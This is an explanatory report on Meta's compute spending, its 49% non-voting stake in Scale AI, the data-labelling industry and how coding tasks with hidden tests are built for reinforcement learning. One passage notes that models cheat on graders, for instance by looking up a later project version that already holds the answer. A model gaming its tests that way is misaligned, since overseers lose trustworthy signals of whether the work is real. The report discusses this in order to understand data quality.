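# Owning both compute and data labelling: does it give one AI developer control of the development pipeline?

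## What are compute and data labelling, and what would it mean to control both?

The most capable AI models depend on both compute and data labelling. Compute is the chips, data centres and electrical power that a company uses to train and run its models. Data labelling is the paid human work of producing example answers, rankings, grading rules, test tasks and corrections for training. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, commonly buy some of each from other firms. A company that sells data labelling is called a data vendor.

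In June 2025 Meta, one of the largest owners of AI data centres, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a leading data vendor. The purchase lent support to the untested claim that a developer owning both data centres and a large labelling firm controls AI development from end to end. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of a new model, also lends it some support, describing investment in the whole stack, from research and training to the Hyperion data centre.

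The worry that one developer could control the pipeline is reasonable. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over several complementary layers matters more than a large share of any single market, because products that look like competitors may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. It also acknowledges that integration can cut costs and produce a more coherent service. However, the industry looks more like a web than the line that "end to end" suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations. A firm can supply another in one relationship and depend on it in another, and some links form closed loops. The map omits private deals, so the real web has even more links.

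### From chips to release

Compute starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds machines that manufacturers need. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud put the chips in data centres and rent out time on them. Some developers train on their own compute and others rent. A developer that owns its data centres usually still buys the chips from other companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts one firm's share of the market for AI accelerators (specialised AI chips) at about 86%, and Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip fabrication at 92%.

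Bulk text, images and other media come next. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the sources for Claude Opus 5: Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawler, licensed and private datasets, chats that users allowed it to use, text that other models generated, and physical texts it acquired. The total exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists much the same categories, plus public posts on Facebook and Instagram, a source few rivals have. Paid labellers play a small part in this. Meta trains its AI mostly on unlabelled data, and the labels that do exist record things like topic, safety or a human rating.

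Pre-training turns the bulk material into a "base model" that has broad knowledge but little ability to use it helpfully. The model makes predictions about the data, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to reduce the errors. Compute matters most at this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

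In post-training, developers shape the base model with examples, feedback and practice tasks. The experts call this stage moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, though machine-generated data is reducing the labour. They also find that capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. Data vendors do most of their business at the post-training stage. Meta says "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" curated Muse Spark's data, but doesn't name a vendor. In the system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes hiring workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave.

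Developers evaluate models during and after training. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house and brought in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Data vendors also supply tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, contains 1,865 programming problems from 41 software projects, with part of the set kept private so that models could not train on it. Anthropic's system card includes results on this benchmark, so a developer can cite a test from a company in which a competitor holds 49%.

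At release, the developer builds the model into a product, such as a chat service with filters and web access, or sells access to other companies' programmers. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download. Cloud companies, app makers and business customers all have a role in release, and the developer uses feedback from users in later training. Owning data centres and a labelling firm does not by itself give the developer customers.

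### One coding problem, from order to weights

As an example of data labelling, suppose a developer's engineers notice that their model writes payment software that fails when two customers pay at the same moment. They order several hundred practice problems on this kind of failure from a vendor, which recruits experienced programmers to write them.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes how such a problem is made for a benchmark written by programmers from the freelance network Toptal. The programmer first submits a draft with three parts: a real software project frozen at an exact version, a request written like a workplace ticket, and a grading plan. In the payment example, the ticket might report that two simultaneous payments both go through when the account can cover only one. After the draft is approved, the programmer builds the working environment, the grader and a reference solution,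 then confirms that the reference solution scores 100% and the untouched code 0%. A frontier model then attempts the task five times. Many submissions do not reach the final benchmark. Thirty-nine experts contributed, but the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them. The most common recorded fault was a reference solution that nobody had tested.

A finished task pairs a specification with hidden tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 such tasks from the vendor Surge AI, 1,000 of which use a real software project. Some of the hidden tests fail on the original code and pass after the requested change. Others pass both before and after it, and catch solutions that break something else. For the payment problem, the grader would send two payments at once, check that the software refuses one, and confirm that ordinary payments still work.

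The developer now uses the task in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a loop in which the model attempts the task, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the weights. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. If 2 of 64 attempts pass, the average reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. Each success scores 0.97 above the average and each failure 0.03 below it, so the update makes the steps in the two successes much more likely and the others slightly less so. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore want hard tasks that the model solves at least occasionally, and they may drop a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

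Although the model never sees the tests, they determine what it learns. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identifies two ways tests go wrong. They can reward a bad fix, such as one that guards only the payment route the grader tries, or penalize a good one, perhaps because it words its refusal differently from the reference solution. The paper concludes that neither the pass rate nor the training reward can show that a task rewards all correct fixes and no others. Models also find ways to cheat, such as looking up a later version of the project that already contains the answer. The buyer therefore depends heavily on the care of whoever wrote the grader.

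### The kinds of labelled data

Practice problems are one of several products that labelling firms sell, and some of these products are easier to make without people than others.

Example answers are complete responses of the quality the developer wants, often written by an expert in the field. The developer trains the model to reproduce them, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

Human preference ranking asks people to compare two or more answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer then uses these choices to reward the kind of answer people prefer, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

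AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model that scores answers against written principles or a checklist. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows how to turn a checklist, or rubric, into a training reward, using an ordinary language model as the judge.

Practice environments for reinforcement learning are simulated settings where a model can act, such as a code project, a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. Each comes with tasks and a grader, as in the payment problem.

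AI feedback often moves human work to another point instead of removing it. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a Surge AI benchmark, found that three model graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. But staff-level engineers had written the 1,287 criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), an automated system wrote the rubrics, and a small model trained on them did better than one trained on rubrics from a rival automated method. Both models were scored against rubrics written by human experts. Developers can go further without a vendor in coding. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, draws about 4,000 practice tasks from public sources, including some that software generated with no human annotation. This is evidence that a substitute exists, but it does not settle whether the substitute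 is good enough at the frontier.

### Forms of integration

Vertical integration means that one firm owns, or holds a stake in, successive stages of production that separate firms could run. In the textbook extreme, a single company controls the whole chain and has a monopoly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser model that fits AI better, in which a few integrated firms compete with each other, as American car makers did in the mid-twentieth century. The forms of integration below are ordered from the weakest control over the labelling work to the strongest.

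A long contract secures a supply for the developer but leaves the vendor independent. The developer can also pay for exclusivity so that no rival receives the same tasks. Two founders of companies that build practice environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

A minority stake gives the developer a share of the vendor's profits and perhaps some influence, depending on voting rights, board seats and side agreements. Cen and colleagues treat investment as a different kind of link from ownership and control, but warn that it can create financial dependence and conflicts of interest. On paper, Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI falls into this category.

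With an in-house team, the developer employs the labellers or their managers directly. Barber and Denain report that developers have recently shifted towards in-house teams to avoid the vendor's margin, to keep their training priorities secret, and because they already employ experts in some subjects, notably AI research. Running a team gives a developer close control over the work, but no control over the vendors that serve other developers.

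Full ownership of a vendor also lets a developer decide what the vendor sells, to whom and at what price, but it has a drawback. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), which cites the data company Databricks buying the model-training firm MosaicML in 2023, uses a mathematical model to analyse a merger between a model developer and a company that deploys its models. The merged firm no longer pays an internal licence fee, so it invests more in adapting the model. But if it commits to its own model, it can't switch to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt. The setting is different, but a developer that buys a labelling firm similarly gets cheaper work from its own vendor and has less freedom to use a better one.

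### Three tests of control

"Control" can mean several things, and a developer may have one without the others. Three tests separate them.

A developer has self-supply if it can make its models without outside suppliers. It has power over rivals if it can deny, delay, observe or alter what competing developers need. It has freedom from outside checks if it can act without involving outsiders who could refuse, notice or report.

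A developer with its own data centres and a good in-house labelling team comes fairly close to self-supply, except for chips. It would not have power over rivals, because they could still buy from Surge AI, Mercor and other vendors. Nvidia, by contrast, has power over rivals but lacks self-supply. It trains its own models and could hurt many other developers by withholding chips, but it relies on TSMC to manufacture them.

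Freedom from outside checks is harder to observe. Hopkins and colleagues argue that an integrated firm makes decisions alone and behind "vertical walls", which leaves those affected with few ways to seek a remedy. Outsiders see little even without integration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, and Meta's training summary, which follows a European Commission template, gives broad categories of data but names no suppliers. Some of the best-placed outsiders are suppliers, because a vendor's staff see what a developer orders and a cloud company can refuse to serve it. A developer that moves this work in-house loses those checks, even if its rivals notice no change in their own supply. Regulators and external testers can still check it, but only as far as the law or the developer allows.

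## What did Meta get when it invested in Scale AI?

Meta got non-voting shares, a reported claim on years of Scale AI's labelling work, and Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI effort. It did not get the legal right to run Scale, but it may have more practical influence than its shareholding implies, because Wang still chairs Scale's board while working for Meta. The deal added nothing to Meta's compute, which Meta was already building with a far larger budget.

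### The price and where the money went

Before the June 2025 deal, Meta was already a customer and shareholder of Scale. It had bought data from Scale since 2019 and had taken about half a million shares when Scale raised $1 billion in 2024, according to a profile of Wang in Fortune (2025). Scale was worth $13.8 billion before the deal, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

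Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the price at around $15 billion in cash, while Fortune (2025) gave $14.3 billion, which has become the usual figure. Paying $14.3 billion for 49% implies a valuation of $29.2 billion, in line with Scale's statement that the deal valued it at over $29 billion. That is more than double the earlier valuation, but it comes from a single buyer, who was also getting Wang and a supply of data, so the shares alone would probably have sold for less.

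Much of Meta's money seems to have gone to Scale's existing shareholders, whereas money invested in a young company usually stays there to pay for growth. *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI*, an article in the startup-investing newsletter Newcomer, described the payment as a dividend that let investors take out cash and still keep some of any future gains.

Existing shareholders would like this because they could receive more in cash than their stakes had been worth and still own shares. Suppose a fund owned 1% of Scale before the deal, worth $138 million at the old valuation. If Scale paid out the full $14.3 billion, the fund would receive $143 million. New shares for Meta would shrink the fund's stake to 0.51%, which would be worth another $149 million at the new valuation.

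The companies have not published how much of the money stayed in Scale. According to Axios, Scale said employees and investors would share in the proceeds, but *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, a newsletter analysis, describes the deal as also paying for growth. One of Scale's later investors told Newcomer that the deal was essentially an exit and that Scale had no future as the company it had been.

### A claim on Scale's labelling work

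Part of Meta's investment may have been an advance payment for data. Two people familiar with the deal said Scale had to do future work for Meta in return for a "big chunk" of the money (Albergotti, 2025, *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk*).

Meta's accounts make a large advance payment seem unlikely. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly filing for June 2025, records an equity investment of $13.79 billion, which leaves about $0.5 billion of the $14.3 billion total for everything else. A company that pays ahead for services would normally record the payment as a separate asset, so the prepaid part was probably small, or else Scale took on an obligation that Meta did not value separately. Albergotti was also writing two days before the companies announced the deal, and he wrongly expected Wang to stay on as Scale's chief executive.

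According to a summary by the financial news site TipRanks, a person who worked on the deal told Forbes that Meta planned to pay Scale at least $450 million a year for five years, or over half of Meta's "annual AI spend", whichever was lower. At $450 million a year, the total would be $2.25 billion. Scale told Forbes that its 2024 revenue was $870 million, so each year's payment would equal about half of that.

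The value of this promise depends on what "AI spend" covers, which the summary does not define. The term can hardly mean everything Meta spends on AI. Meta's capital spending alone was tens of billions of dollars in 2025. If that spending were $70 billion and even a tenth of it counted as AI spend, half of that tenth would be $3.5 billion, and the lower limit would never apply.

The clause makes more sense if it refers to a smaller budget, such as Meta's purchases of labelled data. The alternative would then apply whenever that budget fell below about $900 million. If Meta spent $600 million on outside data in a year, it would owe Scale a little over $300 million. Scale would be guaranteed a share of Meta's orders but not a set income, and Meta could pay less by moving work in-house. This is an inference from the wording, because the contract is private.

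Nothing in these accounts suggests that Scale agreed to work only for Meta. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* refers to "priority access", which would matter most when a particular kind of expert is scarce and Scale must choose whose order to fill first. Wang and his interim successor, Jason Droege, said that Scale would continue to serve other companies. Newcomer still expected Scale to lose work from Meta's rivals, such as Google and OpenAI, but reported Meta's argument that Meta's sales team could more than make up the loss by selling Scale's services to other businesses.

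### Wang and the people who went with him

Meta's purchase was a hire-and-invest deal, in which a company pays for a stake or a licence and hires the leaders without buying the whole business. Axios compared it with Microsoft's 2024 hiring of the chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection and several of his colleagues, and with Google's similar arrangement with Character.AI that year.

Forbes reports that Wang took roughly ten employees with him from Scale, which had about 1,500 staff according to Axios. Meta had hired a leader and a few specialists, not a labelling operation, so it still had to order data from Scale as a customer.

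According to Newcomer, investors were unsure which earlier deal to compare Meta's investment with. Scale pitched it as similar to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, with Meta as a large backer of a company that keeps growing on its own. The less flattering comparison was with Inflection, where the leaders left and a much smaller business carried on. Newcomer concluded that the deal would probably be a mixture of both.

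Meta urgently needed new leadership. Newcomer reported that Behemoth, Meta's large Llama 4 model, had disappointed and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had broken up the AI division's structure. Wang was not an AI researcher, but Albergotti thought he understood the AI landscape "perhaps better than most" and noted that Scale's clients included nearly all the leading AI companies. By October 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer. In *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Witman (2026) traced the origin of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, to a phone call between Wang and Zuckerberg.

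### Who controls Scale now?

In its June 2025 filing, Meta states that it does "not have significant influence over Scale AI's operations". Significant influence is an accounting term. A US company that controls another includes the other's finances in its own accounts. If it has significant influence but not control, it normally records its share of the other company's profit or loss. Without significant influence, it can record a private shareholding at cost and adjust the figure only for a loss in value or a visible change in price. Meta chose this treatment, so its accounts do not include 49% of Scale's profit or loss, and its shareholders learn little about how Scale is doing.

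Accounting rules presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the voting shares. Meta's 49% stake carries no votes, which also kept the purchase out of automatic merger review. But the rules list other signs of influence, including a board seat, an exchange of managers and large transactions between the two companies, and all of these are present to some degree. Meta could answer that Wang sits on the board as Scale's founder and not as Meta's representative. The filing gives the conclusion without the reasoning, and a judgement made for accounting purposes is weak evidence of how much weight Scale's managers give to Meta's wishes.

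Wang has kept a senior role at Scale. The first reports said only that he would stay on the board. Scale AI (2026) quoted him as "Founder and Chairman of the Board" when it announced a new chief executive, Francis deSouza, in July 2026. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) still described him in December 2026 as Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. The board appoints the chief executive, so a senior Meta executive chaired the body that decided who would run Scale. That doesn't mean Meta made the choice. DeSouza came from Google Cloud, part of one of Meta's main competitors, and a chair does not manage the company day to day.

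The votes matter more than the title, and who holds them is not publicly settled. Meta does not, since Estrada still describes Meta's stake as non-voting. In the only account of where the votes went, a person familiar with the terms told Newcomer in June 2025 that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not had voting control before.

If every share has one vote and Wang votes Meta's 49%, he needs only a little over 1% from his own shares to have a majority. If Meta's shares carry no votes, the other 51% hold all the voting power, and he needs more than half of that, or about 25.5% of all shares. Newcomer's account is plausible because it fits with a stake that is non-voting in Meta's hands, but it relies on one unnamed source who spoke before the final announcement. Wang may well control Scale, but this is unconfirmed, and as a private company Scale does not have to publish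 who votes its shares.

If Wang controls Scale, Meta's influence over Scale depends on its relationship with one employee. Zuckerberg is in a strong position in that relationship because he controls Meta. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, his holding companies have about 56.1% of the votes, enough to decide most shareholder votes alone. Meta also plans a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening his control.

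Each link in that chain is weaker than ownership. As a director, Wang has a legal duty to act in Scale's interest, even where Meta would prefer something else. He could also leave Meta, and might take the votes with him, depending on terms that neither company has published. Meta's leverage as a customer may be more dependable. A buyer that accounts for a large part of a supplier's sales can influence its priorities without votes, by placing or withholding orders. But Scale has other customers to consider, and Estrada lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War alongside Meta.

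### How much of its compute does Meta own?

Meta spent $29.5 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2025, about twice the price of its Scale stake. In October 2025 it expected capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, to reach $70–72 billion for the year (Fortune, 2025). In its next annual results, Meta forecast $115–135 billion for 2026 (Meta, 2026). By October 2026 it had raised the range to $135–145 billion, about twice the 2025 level (Meta, 2026).

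Spending has also risen during the year. Based on Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), it was $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In July, Meta (2026) reported $31.1 billion for the second quarter, and spending reached $34.9 billion in the third. To reach its forecast, Meta would have to spend another $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter. At the third-quarter rate, the price of the Scale stake would cover less than six weeks of this spending. These figures also include offices and the servers that run Facebook, Instagram and the advertising business, so AI accounts for only part of the total.

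Meta owns most of the facilities and machines it uses today, measured by accounting value. The table compares what it owned and rented at two dates, using its quarterly filings and *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its March 2026 accounts.

| In billions of dollars | End of June 2025 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 147.0 | 194.8 |
| Assets already in use under operating leases | 15.7 | 23.3 |
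| Payments due on leases not yet begun | 52.6 | 182.9 |
| Other binding purchase commitments | 28.0 | 237.7 |

Together, the first two rows suggest that Meta owned about 89% of these assets by value in March 2026. The figure is approximate because property and equipment includes a small amount under finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, and both rows include assets unrelated to AI. Dollar values also don't measure what share of Meta's computing runs on rented machines.

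The third row suggests that Meta will rent much more in future. Its leases not yet begun had reached $279 billion by the end of June 2026, and it signed about $68 billion more in July, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026). These leases are mostly for data centres and network infrastructure, start at various dates up to 2036 and run for up to 30 years. BTW Media explains that a company can sign a lease before the building is ready, and the debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet until the lease starts. The $279 billion is therefore a total of future payments, some of them decades away, rather than money Meta has borrowed.

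That makes it risky to compare the lease total with the $195 billion of property. An owned building appears at cost minus depreciation, while a lease total adds up every future payment. A leased data centre may also contain servers that Meta owns. Even so, leases not yet begun grew more than fivefold in a year, far faster than property and equipment.

Meta's arrangement for Hyperion, the Louisiana data centre it presents as part of its investment in the whole stack, falls between owning and renting. In June 2025 Meta set aside $2.04 billion of data-centre assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to contribute to an outside partner that would develop data centres with it. In October it announced a $27 billion agreement with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to finance and develop Hyperion, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*, a Greek news story. The filing that describes the June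 plan doesn't name the site, but the plan matches this agreement.

Meta holds only 20% of the venture that owns its Hyperion data centre and will provide almost $6 billion towards construction, as Invest24 reported from a credit-rating report. Hyperion is the largest of Meta's 29 data centres and could eventually draw up to 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of four million American homes. The arrangement spares Meta much of the construction cost while its building programme is using up its cash. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $2.1 billion more on operations and capital projects than its operations brought in. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion in June 2025 to $83.7 billion a year later.

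Meta also buys computing power directly from cloud companies. In June 2025 it listed servers, data centres and consumer hardware among its binding commitments, which totalled $28 billion, but did not mention cloud services. By March 2026 it listed outside cloud capacity first, and the total was $238 billion. The total reached $349 billion by the end of June, according to Arkolith. Meta does not report the cloud portion separately, so these totals overstate its cloud commitments.

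What Meta rents affects how far it supplies its own computing power. With a long lease on a building, Meta can install and run its own machines there for decades, which is close to owning the site. Under a cloud contract, another company owns and operates the machines, so Meta depends on an outside supplier.

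## What happened to Scale AI and its customers after the deal?

Google, Scale AI's largest customer, reportedly decided to leave within days of the deal, and OpenAI confirmed a week later that it was leaving too. Scale turned to selling AI software to companies and governments. Its 2026 revenue was about half of what it had forecast for 2025 before Meta invested. Meta kept buying data from Scale's rivals, then assigned thousands of its own engineers to write training tasks.

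### Google and OpenAI pull out

According to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue that year, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. In the week of the deal, Google talked to several of Scale's competitors about taking over the work and sought to end all its key contracts with Scale. Two of the unnamed sources said labelling contracts allowed a quick exit.

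The sources said Microsoft was also backing away, and one said Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not reply. The sources gave the same reason for all these developers: customers send Scale private data and unfinished products to work on, and they feared that Meta would learn their plans.

On 13 June 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company would keep using Scale as one of its many vendors. But six days later Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reported that a spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale. The spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the wind-down had begun before Meta invested.

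Scale's competitors soon said they were gaining business. The chief executive of Handshake, which recruits experts for AI work, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both companies had a commercial interest in making these claims, and nobody has published how much work moved from Scale to its competitors.

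### Layoffs and new customers

On 16 July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and cut 500 contractors. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Droege, the interim chief executive, also reduced the generative AI group, which prepared training data for chatbots, from 16 teams to five. Droege told staff that Scale had expanded the group too quickly and that demand had shifted. According to Mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*, an Israeli news report, he also hoped the new structure would win back customers who had slowed their work with Scale.

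Scale calls its labelling work its data business. It also has an applications business that builds AI tools for companies and governments. In Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), published in September, Droege said that applications were bringing in $200–300 million and that the data business was "very, very large". He also said Scale had grown every month since the deal. That could be true even if several customers had left, because Meta had agreed to buy more from Scale.

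Scale AI (2026) was just as positive in its own review of the year. It stated that its data business did best in the second half of 2025 and had become profitable, and that applications revenue more than doubled over the same six months. It also reported signing BP, the insurer Allianz and the Mayo Clinic as customers, and supplying robotics companies with more than 150,000 hours of data. The review doesn't give total revenue or the share of the data business that came from Meta.

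Scale's government work also grew. The US Army gave it a $99 million contract, and in September 2025 the Defense Department agreed to another worth up to $100 million. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the second contract had increased fivefold to $500 million. Scale's software helps the military sift data and make decisions. Since the original $100 million was a ceiling, the $500 million may also be a maximum rather than guaranteed income.

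DeSouza, the new chief executive, started on 10 August 2026. His background is in selling technology to businesses, and Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, wrote that applications were on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale still presented itself as a supplier to the leading developers, claiming in July that its data supported work at "many of the major frontier labs", but it named none of them. Meta was the only frontier developer among the Scale customers Estrada listed in December, though that list was partial.

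DeSouza's first senior hire, finance chief Paul Vogel, starts in January 2027. Announcing the hire on 1 December 2026, deSouza said Scale was deepening its work with the leading labs. In early December, however, the company cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps major AI companies improve their models. According to Livemint, a spokesperson told Business Insider that Scale was still investing in this work and was reorganising the team around what customers now needed.

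### Half the forecast

Scale publishes no accounts, so its revenue figures here are from press reports, which use different measures. The 2024 figure and the 2025 forecast come from Fortune (2025), the run rate from Heath (2026, *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*), and the 2026 projection from Forbes, as reported by Livemint.

| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
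|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $870 million | Revenue for the year |
| 2025 | $2 billion | Forecast made before the deal |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Annual run rate reached during the year |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Projected revenue for the year |

A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. If, as Scale claims, it reached a $1 billion run rate during 2025 and had its best year ever, its 2025 revenue was probably between $870 million and $1 billion. Scale also reports more than $1 billion in "new business" in its review, but that refers to signed contracts, which may bring in money over several years.

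The company therefore grew by only about 7% a year, from $870 million to $1 billion over two years, though it had expected to more than double in one year.

Only part of the shortfall can be blamed on the deal. Google's planned $200 million in spending explains at most a fifth of the gap between the forecast and what Scale probably earned in 2025, and Google had presumably spent some of that money before June. Scale had also missed targets before. In Fortune (2024), Wang predicted that annual recurring revenue, a measure of continuing sales, would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. Weinberg and Huang reported in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* that the company missed both targets in the year before a planned share sale, while Wang was still in charge. The $2 billion forecast may have been too optimistic even without Meta's investment.

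The total also doesn't show how the mix of customers has changed. If Scale's 2026 revenue is $1 billion and applications bring in $400 million, double the lower end of Droege's 2025 range, then data brings in $600 million. If Meta pays the $450 million a year that Forbes reported, all the other data customers together pay $150 million, as much as Google alone spent in 2024. Steady revenue therefore doesn't show that the other developers came back, though the real split could be quite different, since revenue may be well over $1 billion and Meta's contract may let it pay less.

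### Meta buys from Scale's rivals

Meta's researchers reportedly preferred other vendors to Scale, even though Meta had less reason than any other developer to avoid it. *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*, an August 2025 TechCrunch article reposted by Villpress, drew on five people familiar with the matter. They said TBD Lab, the core team within Meta Superintelligence Labs, was buying data from Surge AI and Mercor for its next models. Several sources said researchers there considered Scale's data low quality.

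A Meta spokesperson disputed the complaints about quality. Using several vendors is normal, and Meta had bought from Surge and Mercor before the lab existed, so the purchases alone don't prove that anyone was unhappy with Scale. But they show that Meta, after spending $14.3 billion, still had no single supplier good enough for all its needs. Ruben Mayer, a former senior vice-president at Scale who came to Meta with the deal, left after about two months, although he told TechCrunch that he had been "very happy" there.

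### Would the customers have left anyway?

Scale would probably have lost some business even without the deal. It started with a large, low-paid workforce doing simple labelling, while Surge and Mercor used highly paid experts from the start. As models improved, developers wanted work from doctors, lawyers and scientists. Scale recruited such people through a platform called Outlier, and Reuters reported that a single annotation could cost as much as $100. The complaints from Meta's researchers suggest that Scale had not caught up in every area. Those complaints were about quality rather than ownership, because Meta's researchers had no reason to fear that Meta would see their plans.

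OpenAI gave much the same explanation. Its spokesperson said that over the previous six to twelve months the company had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Before that statement, Forbes had reported that OpenAI was cutting back, and Reuters' sources had said that the decision was several months old. However, Friar had just said that the relationship would continue, and Scale denied any change in OpenAI's spending (Ticong, 2025, *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab*). OpenAI was probably already leaving, and the deal at most sped up its departure.

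Google is a different case because it had planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, which a customer giving up on a supplier would not usually do. It had also been adding other suppliers for more than a year, which fits a gradual move away from Scale. Then, in the week Meta invested, it tried to leave all its key contracts. The reporting depends on unnamed sources, but if the figures are right, the deal was the main cause of the largest known exit.

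Scale also damaged its own reputation that June. Jackson reported that it had left private emails and confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. This gave customers worried about secrecy a reason to leave that was unrelated to Meta's stake. The exposure cannot explain Google's decision if, as Reuters' sources said, that decision followed the news of the deal, but it may have made it harder for Scale to win customers back.

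The two rounds of job cuts probably had different causes. Droege said the July 2025 cuts came because Scale had hired too fast, which fits a company planning for $2 billion in sales, but by saying he hoped to win back customers he effectively admitted that some had left. By December 2026, 18 months had passed since Scale lost Google, so the later cuts are easier to explain by changing demand, and perhaps by Meta's rivals not returning.

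### Meta's engineers become data writers

In March 2026 Meta created a unit called Applied AI to support its Superintelligence Labs. News Ghana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*, which relays reports from Wired, Business Insider and Reuters, said the unit had about 6,500 engineers and product managers. Their main job was to write coding puzzles and problems for training Meta's models, similar to the payment problem described earlier. An internal note said that the models still could not match people at technical work such as writing software, and that Meta wanted more realistic examples to train them on.

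In a leaked recording, Zuckerberg defended the choice of Meta employees over outside contractors, arguing that the employees would produce better data. By one account, he called them far more capable than contract workers. His argument counts against the kind of contractor network that Scale runs, and he referred to Scale's founder, Wang, while making it.

If each of the 6,500 people cost Meta $250,000 a year, an assumed figure that is probably low for experienced engineers, the unit would cost about $1.6 billion a year. That is more than three times Meta's reported minimum payment to Scale. The comparison is imperfect because some of these people did other work and Meta might have employed them anyway. Still, in-house labelling on this scale is an expensive way to avoid a vendor's margin, and it makes sense only if the data is much better or the secrecy is very valuable.

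Many of the engineers hated the work. Meta had told them to join the unit or leave the company, so some called themselves "draftees". Staff told Wired they felt the tasks wasted their skills, according to Financial Express' *Meta's AI overhaul sparks frustration, employees call work 'soul-crushing' and 'repetitive'*. In June 2026 someone interrupted a livestreamed meeting, open to thousands of employees, to insult a senior executive (Stan, 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*). In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) blamed Meta's leaders for wrecking a successful engineering culture in a few weeks. Meta had also just laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, so low morale had more than one cause.

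Meta has since changed how it runs the unit but has not closed it. Zuckerberg conceded in a memo that the company had "made mistakes". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the rollout "atrocious", according to TechRadar's *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again*. By September 2026, Meta had let some employees leave and was asking for volunteers to return to management, according to RTTNews' *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). Reports at the time put the number of people reassigned at about 7,000. Meta has not published evidence on whether the engineers' tasks improved its models.

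### Recording employees at work

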